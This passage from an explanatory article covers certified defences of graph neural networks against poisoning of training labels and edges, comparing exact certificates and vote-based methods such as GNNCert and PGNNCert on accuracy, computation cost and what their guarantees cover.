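where y_i is 1 or −1 for the class of training image i, and Q_i measures how similar the network finds that image to the test image. The best attack changes the labels with the largest contributions first. For example, if the contributions are 3, 3, 2 and −1, their sum is 7. Changing one label lowers it to 1, and changing a second lowers it to −5, so the prediction is safe against one changed label but not two.

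The tests used images of digits and objects, not graphs. On the object dataset CIFAR-10, the median certificate covered 219 changed labels with ten networks and 173 with 1,000. Dividing the data into many small parts is therefore not always necessary. For networks of ordinary width, the exact certificate is only an approximation, which improves as the network gets wider.

An earlier version of the method, in *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning* (2024), covers GNNs that classify nodes, but it scales to only about 100 to 200 training labels. In its tests, using the graph made predictions more robust to changed labels, so the edges that make a GCN vulnerable to structural attacks can also help it resist attacks on its training labels.

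*Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* gives guarantees against changed labels, changed edges or both. Its method works with any GNN, but only for node classification. The paper also shows why simply dividing the labels or edges among several networks fails on citation networks. A GCN trained on all the available labels in Cora-ML was 79% accurate, but a vote of 80 GCNs, each trained on a share of those labels, was only about 40% accurate. When the edges were divided instead, a vote over more than about 30 groups did worse than a network without edges.

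Each network can fill in the missing data by predicting labels for more nodes and adding edges between nodes that probably belong to the same class, then train again on the result. This generally restored accuracy on clean data to between 70% and 80%, even with hundreds of networks, and allowed certificates against many more changes.

The same paper tested PGNNCert on node classification, and on every dataset its certified accuracy was below that of a network that ignores edges. That result doesn't settle how well PGNNCert works for classifying whole graphs.

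The remedy helps only when at least about 60% of edges join nodes of the same class. On the smaller citation networks, a certificate against changes to both labels and edges allowed only about ten groups and gave almost no guarantee against even one change. The remedy also wouldn't transfer to molecules, because their atoms have no class labels.

### The price of a vote

Voting takes more computation than a single prediction. GNNCert runs the classifier 30 times per graph, while the smoothing methods in Xia and colleagues' comparison ran it 1,000 times. For the 1,370 test molecules from NCI1, GNNCert took 22 seconds and the other methods took between 525 and 4,488 seconds. Certificates against poisoning take more computation because they require many trained networks, and the certificate for altered edges in citation networks used 800 of them.

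The loss of accuracy on unaltered graphs varies more. GNNCert was at most 3% less accurate than an ordinary GIN on six of the eight datasets, but up to 15% less accurate on NCI1 and a set of Reddit discussions. Voting seems to reduce accuracy least where the edges matter least, since the six include D&D, PROTEINS and ENZYMES, where GNNs did no better than Errica and colleagues' baseline that ignores edges. Using fewer groups reduces the loss, but also the number of flips that the vote can certify.

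The guarantee applies only to the vote, so a user who wants it has to use the vote for every prediction. The original GCN may still change its label after one flip, as in the four-node example.

The guarantee also does not ensure that the label is correct. If a vote certifies ethanol's label against one edge flip, it must give ethylene oxide the same label, although only ethylene oxide is a mutagen.
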